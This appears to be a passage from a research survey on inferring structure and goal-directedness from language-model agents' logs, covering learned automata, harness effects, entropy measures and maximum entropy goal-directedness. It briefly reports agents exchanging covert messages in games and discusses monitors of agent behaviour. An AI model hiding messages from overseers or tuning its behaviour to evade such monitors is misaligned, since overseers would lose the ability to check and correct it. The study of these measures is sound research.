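The second step is to arrange the logs in a prefix tree, which has one node for each distinct beginning of a log. Here the tree is a single branch of six nodes, one for the start and one for each of the five activities. The two searches have separate nodes because different activities came before them.

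The third step merges all nodes that end in the same activity. The two search nodes become one state, which leaves five states: start, user, search, edit and execute. An edit now leads back to the search state, so the automaton contains a loop. It accepts the original log and also unobserved logs, such as a single search followed by execute, or ten rounds of searching and editing. Finally, the method deletes any transition that occurred only once, unless it is the only way out of its state.

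Merging discards information about order. In all 100 runs, the first search was followed by an edit action and the second by an execute action, but the automaton gives edit and execute a 50% probability each after any search.

### Results on twelve collections

The automata have between 7 and 43 states. Cho and colleagues tested them by replaying held-out logs. Replay fitness, the share of a log's activities for which the automaton has a matching transition, was at least 0.997 on every collection. The table shows six of the twelve collections. Its last two columns give results from a second algorithm, Alergia, and from a classifier that predicts failed runs.

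| Collection | Tasks | Activities | States | States with Alergia | Failure prediction (AUROC) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| tau2-bench telecom | customer service | 42 | 43 | 75 | 0.941 |
| WebArena | websites | 24 | 25 | 149 | 0.903 |
| ATBench | safety tests | 14 | 15 | 15 | 0.894 |
| AgentNet | desktop software | 24 | 25 | 45 | 0.890 |
| SWE-agent | coding | 24 | 25 | 35 | 0.799 |
| SWE-smith | coding (synthetic) | 9 | 10 | 10 | 0.703 |

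Each activity gets one state and the start gets another, so the number of states doesn't measure the complexity of the behaviour. The telecom automaton would have 43 states whether the agent planned its calls, followed a script or picked tools at random, as long as every activity occurred. If the analyst recorded only who sent each message, the SWE-smith automaton would shrink from ten states to five.

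The automata also rejected at least 99.9% of logs whose activities Cho and colleagues had shuffled. This is an easy test to pass, because one forbidden transition is enough for a rejection. In the SWE-agent logs, about half of all messages are labelled "user", including the output of the agent's commands, and the automaton doesn't allow two user messages in a row. If a log has 20 messages and ten are labelled "user", only 11 of the 184,756 ways to arrange the roles keep the user messages apart. This rule alone would therefore reject more than 99.99% of the shuffled versions of that log.

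Turn-taking also explains most of the next result. Cho and colleagues estimated the uncertainty about the next activity, in bits, for three collections:

| Previous activities known | SWE-agent | SWE-smith | Mind2Web (websites) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.16 | 1.98 | 1.69 |
| 1 | 1.06 | 0.63 | 0.74 |
| 2 | 0.80 | 0.55 | 0.79 |
| 3 | 0.79 | 0.55 | 0.68 |

Knowing the previous activity lowers the uncertainty by 51% to 68%. For SWE-agent the fall is 1.10 bits. But if user and agent take strict turns, knowing whose turn it is removes one bit on its own, so the identity of the previous activity contributes only about 0.1 bits beyond that. (The Mind2Web figures rise between one and two known activities. Extra knowledge can't increase average uncertainty, so these estimates must be off by a few hundredths of a bit.)

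Cho and colleagues trained a classifier to predict failure from features of each run. They scored it by AUROC, the chance that it ranks a random failed run as more likely to fail than a random successful one. Guessing scores 0.5. The best score was 0.941, for the telecom agents, but the features included message lengths and error rates, which don't come from the automaton. In a like-for-like comparison on SWE-agent, features organised by state scored 0.813, and features of the activity sequence alone scored 0.793. Replay fitness by itself scored about 0.5.

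A monitor that stops runs early had an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 0.904 on SWE-agent. Flagging every run would have scored 0.914, because 84% of the runs failed.

No single pattern distinguished failed runs from successful ones. Failed SWE-agent runs contained about twice as many loops as successful ones, but in WebArena the successful runs contained more. An agent can also fail and still have a goal. For example, an agent that keeps editing the wrong file may be trying to fix the bug as instructed.

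### Last activities are not causal states

A causal state groups pasts that have the same probability distribution over futures, while these automata group pasts that end in the same activity. An automaton can therefore merge pasts that belong to different causal states, or separate pasts that belong to the same one.

Pasts that end in the same activity can have different futures, like the two searches in the example. This also happens in the SWE-agent logs, where knowing the last two activities instead of one lowers the uncertainty about the next from 1.06 to 0.80 bits. After a reply from the user, the automaton's state records only that a reply came, not whether the agent had been searching or editing. Cho and colleagues confirm that the automaton's forecasts match those of a simple table of which activity follows which, to within 0.0009 bits. A predictor that used the last seven activities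 reduced the average code length on SWE-agent from 1.07 to 0.69 bits.

Pasts that end in different activities can also have the same future. If two tools are both always followed by a tool output, the automaton's forecasts are identical after either tool, but it has a separate state for each.

The conference abstract of *Automata from Agent Traces* calls the automaton "provably minimal". The revised paper's abstract drops this phrase and describes the automaton as recording which activities directly follow which others. This description is accurate and does not claim that the automaton is the smallest optimal predictor.

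### Merging by future behaviour

Alergia starts from the same prefix tree but merges two nodes only if their observed futures are statistically compatible. Suppose that n₁ logs reach one node and f₁ of them continue with a certain activity, while n₂ logs reach another node and f₂ of them continue with that activity. The nodes are compatible if

|f₁/n₁ − f₂/n₂| ≤ √(½ ln(2/α)) × (1/√n₁ + 1/√n₂)

for every possible next activity, and if the nodes that follow them pass the same test. The analyst chooses α, and a smaller α leads to more merging. Cho and colleagues used 0.005.

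In the search-edit-search example, an edit always follows the first search and never the second, so the left-hand side is 1. With 12 runs the right-hand side is just below 1, so Alergia keeps the two searches separate, but with 11 runs it merges them. If an edit followed the first search 80% of the time and the second 20% of the time, Alergia would need 34 occurrences of each search to separate them.

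Alergia is closer to causal-state reconstruction because it compares futures. Like CSSR, it can split or merge states wrongly when data are scarce. The version in these studies labels each state with an activity and never merges states with different labels, so each model has at least one state per activity. Any extra states are places where earlier history seemed to change the forecasts. In the table, Alergia found ten extra states for SWE-agent and 124 for WebArena. It found none for SWE-smith, although knowing two past activities instead of one lowers the uncertainty there by 0.08 bits. Alergia can therefore miss weak dependence on earlier history.

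Cho and colleagues treat the additional states as a drawback because each has fewer observations. The objection is reasonable for predicting failure, since in cross-validation the same classifier did no better with Alergia's automata on any of nine collections. But someone looking for an agent's memory needs the distinctions that merging states by last activity removes.

In *ATLAS*, Lopez-Miguel, Bartocci and colleagues (2026) applied Alergia to an agent that tests computer security. They ran the agent 20 times on each of 12 deliberately vulnerable virtual machines, with a limit of 20 turns. A language model sorted the agent's commands and the machine's responses into a small set of categories, and Alergia then learned one automaton per machine from the resulting command-response pairs. Two of the automata they describe had 57 and 41 states. They simplified each to seven states to explain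 how the agent succeeded.

The automata were also used to guide smaller language models. In the most effective version, a program tracked the current state and suggested one next step at a time. With this help, a 14-billion-parameter model succeeded in 23 of 60 runs, up from 1, and an 8-billion-parameter model succeeded in 17, up from 3. The automata evidently contained useful information about the tasks, but the program also discouraged repetition and detected dead ends, and the experiment doesn't show how much of the improvement came from these additions.

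Lopez-Miguel and colleagues marked the last step of each run as a success or a failure, and the guidance directed the agent toward the states marked as successes. The agent's goal therefore cannot be inferred from the automata. Each state describes both the agent and the machine, so the automaton models their joint process. With 20 runs per machine, each node in the original tree occurs at most 20 times. At α = 0.005, Alergia would merge two such nodes even if an activity followed one of them 80% of the time and the other 20%.

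### The model or the harness

A harness, or scaffold, is the software that connects a language model to its tools. It supplies the prompts, determines which tools are available and passes back the results, so some of the structure in a log comes from the harness. *Are Agents Probabilistic Automata?* (Koohestani, Li and colleagues, 2025) shows that a finite automaton can describe every log an agent could produce if the harness limits the agent to a fixed amount of memory and the analyst sorts its situations into finitely many classes in a suitable way. This holds whichever language model the agent uses.

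Cho and colleagues built one automaton for each of three customer-service suites, using logs from four models: GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1-mini, o4-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Each automaton replayed each model's logs with a fitness of 1.000. They interpret this as evidence that the harness shapes the structure of behaviour more than the language model does.

Replay alone can't support that conclusion. The pooled automaton contains nearly every transition that any of the four models made, so it would replay all their logs well even if the models behaved quite differently. Replay also doesn't measure how often each transition occurs. In the room with the faulty switch, an automaton built from the coin-tosser's log would perfectly replay the logs of the goal-seeker, the waiter and the alternator, because the coin-tosser can produce any observation-action pair after any other.

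A better test is to build the automaton from one model's logs and replay another model's logs on it. The average fitness was 0.962 for airline tasks, 0.972 for retail and 0.990 for telecom. So the models mostly make the same kinds of transitions, though the harness enforces some of these by making a tool output follow every tool call. The models' failures were less alike. A failure predictor trained on one model had an average AUROC of 0.877 when tested on the same model and 0.786 when tested on a different one.

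The experiment also varied only the language model, but researchers have to vary both the model and the harness to compare their influence. *Inside the Scaffold* (2026) makes a similar point about studies that compare agents built on different models, and suggests holding the model constant while changing one part of the harness at a time.

Oderinwale (2026), in *Agent trajectories as programs*, compared coding agents using a measure that is 0 when two agents use the same actions equally often and 1 when they have no actions in common. Different generations of models from the same family differed by 0.518, and one model in two harnesses differed by 0.533. Changing the model generation and changing the harness had about the same effect by this measure, but the harness figure depends on an unusual harness, Agentless, which takes the model through a fixed sequence of steps.

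With Agentless, every run took 13 steps whether it succeeded or failed, and the entropy of its action patterns was zero. This fixed routine solved 40.7% of the tasks, while the same model solved 23.9% when it chose its own steps in the SWE-agent harness. A high success rate is therefore not evidence of flexible planning. The model still decides which code to change within each step, but those decisions don't appear in the activity symbols.

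The strongest evidence that models behave in distinctive ways comes from Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Is Behind the Harness?*. They gave 24 models the same small coding tasks and tried to identify each model from its behaviour. Within a single harness, their method was right 91% to 99% of the time, compared with about 4% for guessing. It used 272 features covering the order of actions, the choice of commands and how the agent reports its work, so the result doesn't show that the order of actions alone is enough to identify a model. The method also needed separate reference data for each harness.

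Changing a setting can change an agent's log even when the model and harness stay the same. *Interpreting Coding Agents Through Their Behavioral Trajectories* (2026) reports that raising GPT-5.5's reasoning effort from medium to the highest setting tested increased its average number of tool actions from 24.2 to 43.4. The structure in an agent's log therefore depends on the combination of model, harness and settings, and replay doesn't show how much each contributes.

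### C and E for agents' logs

No study found so far has measured C or E on the logs of language-model agents and compared them with random and scripted agents. Researchers have mostly used plain entropy. *Entropy-Based Observability for AI Agent Behavior* (2026) proposes monitoring the entropy of an agent's action types, but acknowledges that a low value can mean focus or rigidity and a high one exploration or indecision. *When Numbers Start Talking* (2026) compared the numbers that language-model agents sent each other in games with random controls. Externally generated random numbers had the highest entropy, followed by numbers that the models had produced as random, and then covert messages. This shows that the covert messages were not random, but a script that kept sending the same few numbers would also have low entropy.

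The figures from Cho and colleagues allow a rough lower limit on E for the SWE-agent logs. As for English text, E adds up the gaps between h and the uncertainty at each length of history. Since a predictor needed only 0.69 bits per activity, h can't be higher than that. The four published values then give

E ≥ (2.16 − 0.69) + (1.06 − 0.69) + (0.80 − 0.69) + (0.79 − 0.69) ≈ 2.05 bits

About one of these bits encodes whose turn it is. A script that repeated four commands in a fixed order, with a reply after each, would have a period of eight and an E of three bits.

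C is harder to obtain. The entropy of the automaton's states can overestimate it, because each state is just the last activity, so the result is the entropy of a single activity, 2.16 bits. An agent that picked uniformly at random among 24 activities would score log₂ 24 ≈ 4.58 bits, although its C is zero.

### Telling a plan from a habit

Suppose a language-model agent searches for flights and then books one. It may be comparing prices, or it may always book the first flight on the list. If the cheapest flight usually comes first, the logs will look much the same either way.

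Researchers could test whether an agent is pursuing a goal or following a habit by changing the goal and keeping the tools the same. For example, they could ask for the cheapest flight in some runs and the fastest in others. Cho and colleagues' symbols record that the agent called the booking tool but not which flight it booked, so this test needs symbols that include the chosen flight's price and duration. If the agent's choices stay the same under both instructions, it is following a habit. If they change to match the instructions, the agent could still have learned a separate routine for each familiar instruction, so researchers should also try unfamiliar combinations, such as the cheapest flight that arrives before noon.

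A changed instruction may not fully replace the old goal. *Technical Report* (2025) describes agents that managed a simulated portfolio, with goals that included making a profit and reducing emissions. When only the goal was switched, the models that no longer stated the assigned goal nearly always stated a mixture of the two. A log from such an agent could look like neither a clear plan nor an old habit. A model's stated goal is also weaker evidence than its trades.

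The other way is to keep the goal and disturb the task, for example by putting an expensive flight first or making the first search fail. Wang and colleagues' tasks are a good template because they come in pairs that differ in one condition. In one pair, the agent has to run a test and fix a bug. The first test works normally in one version and returns a temporary error that the agent can safely retry in the other. In another pair, an existing test matches the user's instructions in one version and contradicts them in the other. The researchers recorded whether the agent followed the instructions or the outdated test.

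Disturbances should also include changes that don't matter, such as the order of equally good flights. *Causal state binding predicts action control in language agents* (2026) tests whether an agent's actions follow the information that should decide them and ignore irrelevant cues. (The paper uses "causal state" for this deciding information, not in the sense used in computational mechanics.) An agent that fails may be unable to do the task, so Arghal and colleagues gave their agent standard capability tests before disturbing its environment.

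Random and scripted agents should be tested under the same changes. A script's log also changes when its tools return different results, because the log includes those results. Changes in the real agent's actions are evidence of a plan only if they differ from changes in the script's actions and bring the agent closer to the goal it was given.

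## Measures that name a goal

To check whether an agent's actions bring it closer to a goal, an analyst needs a measure that includes the goal. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) proposes one called maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG). MEG formalises the philosopher Daniel Dennett's idea that we are justified in saying a system has a goal when assuming it has one helps us predict its behaviour.

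*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) discusses some of Dennett's examples. Supposing that a falling stone wants to reach the ground doesn't help, because we would still need Newton's laws to explain why its path is a parabola. By contrast, a mechanical description of a neural network that plays Go is a huge list of numbers, while "it wants to win" is short and predicts a good deal of its play.

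### From a goal to a score

To calculate MEG, an analyst first chooses a candidate utility function, which gives each outcome a value. The next step is to work out how a system with that utility would behave at every level of skill. For each average utility that a system could achieve, MEG uses the most random policy that achieves it, so that the prediction assumes nothing beyond the goal and the skill. For a single decision, these policies have the form

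P(action) = e^(β × expected utility of the action) / (sum of the same expression over all actions)

At β = 0 the choice is random, and as β grows it approaches the best action. Negative values of β describe systems that do worse than chance. The score is the largest gain in predictive accuracy over random guessing that any β can provide:

MEG = max over β of the average of [log P(action taken) − log(1 / number of actions)]

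If there are several decisions, their gains are added together.

MacDermott and colleagues illustrate this with a mouse that has cheese on its left or right with equal probability. The utility is +1 if the mouse gets the cheese and −1 if it doesn't. Suppose the mouse goes towards the cheese 80% of the time. The best match is β = ln 2, which predicts a move towards the cheese with probability 2 / (2 + ½) = 0.8. The average log probability of the mouse's moves is then −0.50 nats, compared with −0.69 for guessing, so MEG = 0.19 nats. A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69 nats, which is one bit.

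They also ran experiments in CliffWorld, a simulated 4-by-10 grid. The agent has to get from the top left corner to the top right without stepping onto the cliff between them, while wind sometimes blows it towards the edge. The goal is worth +10, a cliff square −10 and any other square −1. The table gives the scores of policies that take the best action except for a set share of random moves. One column uses the actual reward and the other the best-fitting utility that a small neural network could find.

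| Random moves | MEG, actual reward (nats) | MEG, best-fitting utility (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.4 | 26.1 |
| 30% | 0.95 | 11.0 |
| 50% | 0.20 | 2.9 |
| 90% | 0.008 | 0.09 |

In a second experiment, the optimal policy scored 37.8 for the actual reward, so making one move in ten random removed most of the score. This is probably because the policies MEG uses for comparison make mistakes that lose a lot of reward much less often than mistakes that lose little. Random moves are as common beside the cliff as elsewhere, and the comparison policies can match that only when β is low.

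The second experiment also made the task easier by enlarging the goal. With three goal squares instead of one, the optimal policy's score for the actual reward fell from 37.8 to 16.8. More policies succeed at an easy task, so success is weaker evidence that the agent was aiming for it. The score for the best-fitting utility stayed between 32 and 36, because the agent headed for the nearest goal squares and therefore fitted a narrower goal. (For the one-square goal, the search found a utility that scored only 34.3, less than the actual reward. The search can miss the best utility, so its result is a lower limit.)

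### Scoring the room

In the room with the faulty switch, let the utility be 1 when the room is in state 1 and 0 otherwise. Pushing in state 0 and waiting in state 1 are the right actions, since each leads to state 1 with probability 0.9 and the alternative does so with probability 0.1. The advantage is the same in both states, so each policy in MEG's family takes the right action with some fixed probability. For a controller that takes the right action in a share q of its decisions, the best match is the policy with probability q, and

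MEG = 1 − H(q) bits per decision

where H(q) is the entropy of a coin with bias q.

| Controller | Right actions | MEG for "be in state 1" (bits per decision) |
|---|---|---|
| Goal-seeker | 100% | 1 |
| Careless goal-seeker | 92% | 0.59 |
| Waiter | 50% | 0 |
| Coin-tosser | 50% | 0 |
| Alternator | 50% | 0 |
| Mirror image (seeks 0) | 0% | 1 |

The alternator, which had the highest C and E, scores 0 on MEG. Its pushes are perfectly regular, but they come as often when the light is on as when it is off. MEG depends on what each action does to the light, whereas the alternator's C and E are high because of the regularity itself.

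MEG also differs from the mutual information between observations and actions. When the chance of a flip is one half, the mutual information is at its highest, but the goal-seeker's actions have no effect on the light, so its MEG is 0. MacDermott and colleagues prove that a system's MEG is always 0 for a utility it can't influence.

### What the score depends on

The room is an easy case because the analyst knows how the actions affect the light. In general, MEG requires a model of the environment or the ability to run different policies in it, so a log of one agent's behaviour is not enough. For an agent that negotiates by email, the analyst would need to know how the other side would have replied to messages the agent never sent.

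The analyst also has to supply the candidate goals. If the goal-seeker's real target is missing from the list, its score may be misleadingly low. If the list is too broad, every deterministic system can get the maximum score. For example, the alternator scores one bit for the goal of alternating pushes and waits. MacDermott and colleagues rule out this goal by defining utilities over outcomes that exclude the system's own actions. But a utility could still reward the light for changing at odd-numbered steps and staying the same at even-numbered ones. That goal depends only on the light, and an alternator that pushes at odd-numbered steps is optimal for it.

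The mirror-image controller scores one bit for the goal "be in state 1", even though it avoids that state as much as it can, because a negative β predicts its actions perfectly. A negative β would also predict a mouse that always ran away from the cheese. MacDermott and colleagues point out that consistent failure is no more likely to be an accident than consistent success. They mention the simple correction of making the score negative for any policy that does worse than random.

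A memorised habit is harder to deal with because it can get the maximum score. If the cheese is always on the left and the mouse always goes left, the mouse scores the maximum of 0.69 nats. If the cheese then starts to appear on either side with equal probability, the same habit scores 0. Similarly, a program that replays a memorised route through a maze gets the maximum score only while the walls stay where they are. Without chance flips, the waiter also scores one bit for "be in state 1", whether it starts in state 1 and always does the right thing or starts in state 0 and always does the wrong thing. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that MEG applies only to the situations in which it was measured, and suggest also calculating it under interventions.

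A high score also doesn't show that an agent values an outcome for its own sake. Suppose a controller keeps a lamp on to make a plant grow, and can affect the plant only through the lamp. MacDermott and colleagues prove that in such cases, over all possible utilities, the score for the lamp is at least as high as the score for the plant. An evaluator can therefore find evidence of a distant goal by looking at nearer outcomes, but can't tell from the score which outcome is the final aim.

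### Agents and devices

MEG compares a goal with random guessing, so a system can score well even if a simple mechanical rule explains its behaviour equally well. Orseau and colleagues had already compared goals with mechanical rules in 2018. They considered two hypotheses about an object moving around a grid with four coloured balloons. If it is a device, its moves depend only on what is in front of it and on its last move. If it is an agent, it takes the shortest route to one of the balloons, apart from some errors. They gave the two hypotheses equal prior probability and applied Bayes' rule:

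P(agent | moves) = P(moves | agent) / [P(moves | agent) + P(moves | device)]

The table shows −ln P(moves) under each hypothesis, so a lower number means a better explanation.

| Movement | Device | Agent | More probable |
|---|---|---|---|
| In circles, 25 steps | 18.0 | 37.5 | device |
| Straight to a balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 | agent |
| To a balloon in 66 steps instead of 36 | 83.5 | 72.0 | agent |
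| Towards one balloon, then another | 64.5 | 30.3 | agent |
| Random, 100 steps | 141.6 | 144.1 | device |

For the straight path, the odds in favour of an agent are about 940 to 1. The path that changes direction counts as an agent's only because Orseau and colleagues allowed agents to switch goals. With a fixed goal, the agent hypothesis would have scored 92.1, worse than the device hypothesis.

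The choice of devices matters too. Suppose a device has a separate unknown probability of pushing after each of the two readings, and the goal-seeker spends 100 steps in the room and sees state 1 in 90 of them. The same formulas then give a 91% probability that the goal-seeker is an agent. But they also give an 80% probability for a coin-tosser that sees each state 50 times and pushes half the time in each, because the agent hypothesis needs only one unknown error rate to fit the coin-tosser, while the device hypothesis needs two unknown probabilities. Including devices that ignore the sensor would lower the 80% figure.

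Orseau and colleagues follow Dennett in treating a thermostat as a borderline case, because the rule "heat when it is too cold" is about as simple as the goal "keep the temperature near the target". The goal-seeker in the room is also a borderline case, even though it has the highest possible MEG.

### Tests on language models

A system may also score low because it lacks ability. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, therefore measure how fully a model uses the abilities it has:

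goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) / (best result its abilities allow − random result)

A score of 1 means the model makes full use of its abilities, and a negative score means it does worse than random. In the room with the exact sensor, the goal-seeker scores 1 and its mirror image scores −1. With the unreliable sensor, a controller that has no memory and pushes at every reading of 0 scores 1, because it can't do better without memory. The same behaviour scores less than 1 if the controller has a memory it doesn't use.

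Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in a simulated world of blocks. In one task, the model had to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks, but could only measure their heights imprecisely. To measure each model's ability, the researchers first asked it just to estimate a block's height. They then simulated the towers it could have built with estimates of that quality. All the models took fewer measurements per block when estimating heights was part of a larger task, and most built worse towers than their abilities allowed. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to full goal-directedness. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its results, but not to the level its abilities allowed.

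This method assumes that a model shows its full ability in the short tasks. A low score may also reflect a competing goal from training, such as keeping answers brief. Everitt and colleagues also counted measurements as a separate test of persistence, but some weaker models got stuck repeating the same action, so a high count could reflect habit. The tests date from early 2025, and newer models may behave differently.

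Mistaken beliefs can also make a goal-directed agent look aimless. In their grid experiments, Arghal and colleagues trained a probe to reconstruct the agent's map of the grid from its activations. The probe identified about 70% of the squares correctly. The researchers then worked out the best moves on the reconstructed map. On average, 58% of the moves that were wrong on the real grid were right on this map, which suggests that many errors came from a faulty map. Some of these matches must be luck, because two of the four directions are often equally good in open space. Changing the activations at a single layer, at the positions the probe read, also had no effect on the agent's moves. The experiment therefore doesn't establish that the agent was using this map.

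Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, looked for signs of goal-directedness in a model's activations. They count a policy as more goal-directed if it is more likely to come from maximising a reward that only a few states provide than from a less demanding procedure, such as choosing a policy at random. As a rough equivalent for the language model LLaMA-2-7B, they fine-tuned some versions on one random token per sequence and others on every token. A classifier could use the activations to tell the two groups apart, even on a new dataset. This shows that the two kinds of training affect the activations differently, but not that either version pursues a goal.

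### Do goals lie with the observer?

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. A mouse that runs to the cheese may want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry, and its run fits all three goals. When two mice compete for the same cheese, each mouse's best move depends on the other's, and the calculation quickly becomes intractable. Rajcic and Søgaard also doubt that a system's goal can be recognised from its internals. They trained up to 1,000 small networks on one of two tasks, and a classifier that saw only the networks' weights could not tell which task each had learned. Xu and Rivera's classifier used activations, so this experiment doesn't directly test their method.

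Some of Rajcic and Søgaard's examples are weaker objections to MEG. In a grid with no cheese, or one where every path ends in the same black hole, nothing the mouse does affects its utility, so its MEG is always 0. They object that 0 is then also the maximum, which would make all behaviour equally goal-directed. But a score of 0 only means that the mouse's behaviour provides no evidence of the goal.

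*Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2025) gives a more difficult example, a broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20°. If its goal is taken to be setting the room to 20°, its MEG depends on which actions the analyst thinks it could have taken. The score is log 1 = 0 if 20° is the only possible setting, and the maximum if the analyst counts every setting on the dial. Abel and colleagues conclude that any claim about agency depends on a frame of reference, which includes the boundary between the system and its environment, and what counts as a goal. Samengo came to a similar conclusion from physics. If a demon operating a door lets gas molecules through in one direction only, the gas seems to have the goal of shrinking, but only if the observer leaves the demon out of the system.

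The best reply is that the score depends on a frame but isn't arbitrary. A train's speed also depends on the reference point, but everyone who uses the same one gets the same answer. Analysts who agree on the environment, the available actions and the utility will likewise calculate the same MEG. They can also compare frames by how well they predict behaviour in new situations, which Abel and colleagues consider a promising criterion. For example, if a mouse wants only one particular piece of cheese, it should lose interest when someone replaces that piece with another. Samengo gives the example of a demon that takes weekends off, which makes "the gas wants to shrink" a worse prediction.

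Everitt and colleagues provide some evidence that the scores reflect something about the models. The models they tested ranked in roughly the same order on four tasks, and that order mostly held on a test of whether a model would rebuild a fallen tower. But all these tests used the same world of blocks, so the agreement may not extend to other kinds of work.

Rajcic and Søgaard accept that such measures can be useful if researchers state their assumptions. The same condition applies to C, which changes with the analyst's choice of symbols. The reply can't settle which goal a system has when two goals predict the same actions in every situation that anyone can create.

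### Combining goals with causal states

The two kinds of measure could complement each other. Causal states show which differences between histories matter for predicting the future, and a utility shows which of those differences should change an agent's choice. *Reconstruction of Epsilon-Machines in Predictive Frameworks and Decisional States* (Brodu, 2009) combined them this way for a forecaster.

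Brodu gives the example of someone deciding whether to put equipment outdoors. The payoff is 1 if the equipment is outside in sunshine and −2 if it is outside in rain. If it stays indoors, the payoff is −1 in sunshine and 0 in rain. If the probability of sunshine is p, the expected payoff is 3p − 2 outdoors and −p indoors, so the equipment should go out when p is above one half. Causal states with p = 0.6 and p = 0.8 therefore lead to the same decision, although they give different forecasts. Brodu's decisional states group causal states that share both the best decision and the expected payoff, so these two stay separate because their expected payoffs are −0.2 and 0.4.

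Brodu assumes that the decision doesn't affect the system, which is reasonable for the weather but not for an agent. To extend the idea to agents, an analyst could use the causal states of the environment channel, which predict what would follow any sequence of actions. In the room with the unreliable sensor, the goal "be in state 1" divides the infinitely many causal states into two groups, those where the agent should push and those where it should wait.

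An evaluator can also use this division to choose which histories to compare. In the earlier example with two readings of 0, a light-seeker that uses its memory should wait after the first (at a belief of 0.644) and push after the second (at 0.285). A reflex can't do this. Beliefs of 0.285 and 0.1 call for the same action, so a controller that pushed at one and waited at the other would be responding to a difference that doesn't matter for this goal.
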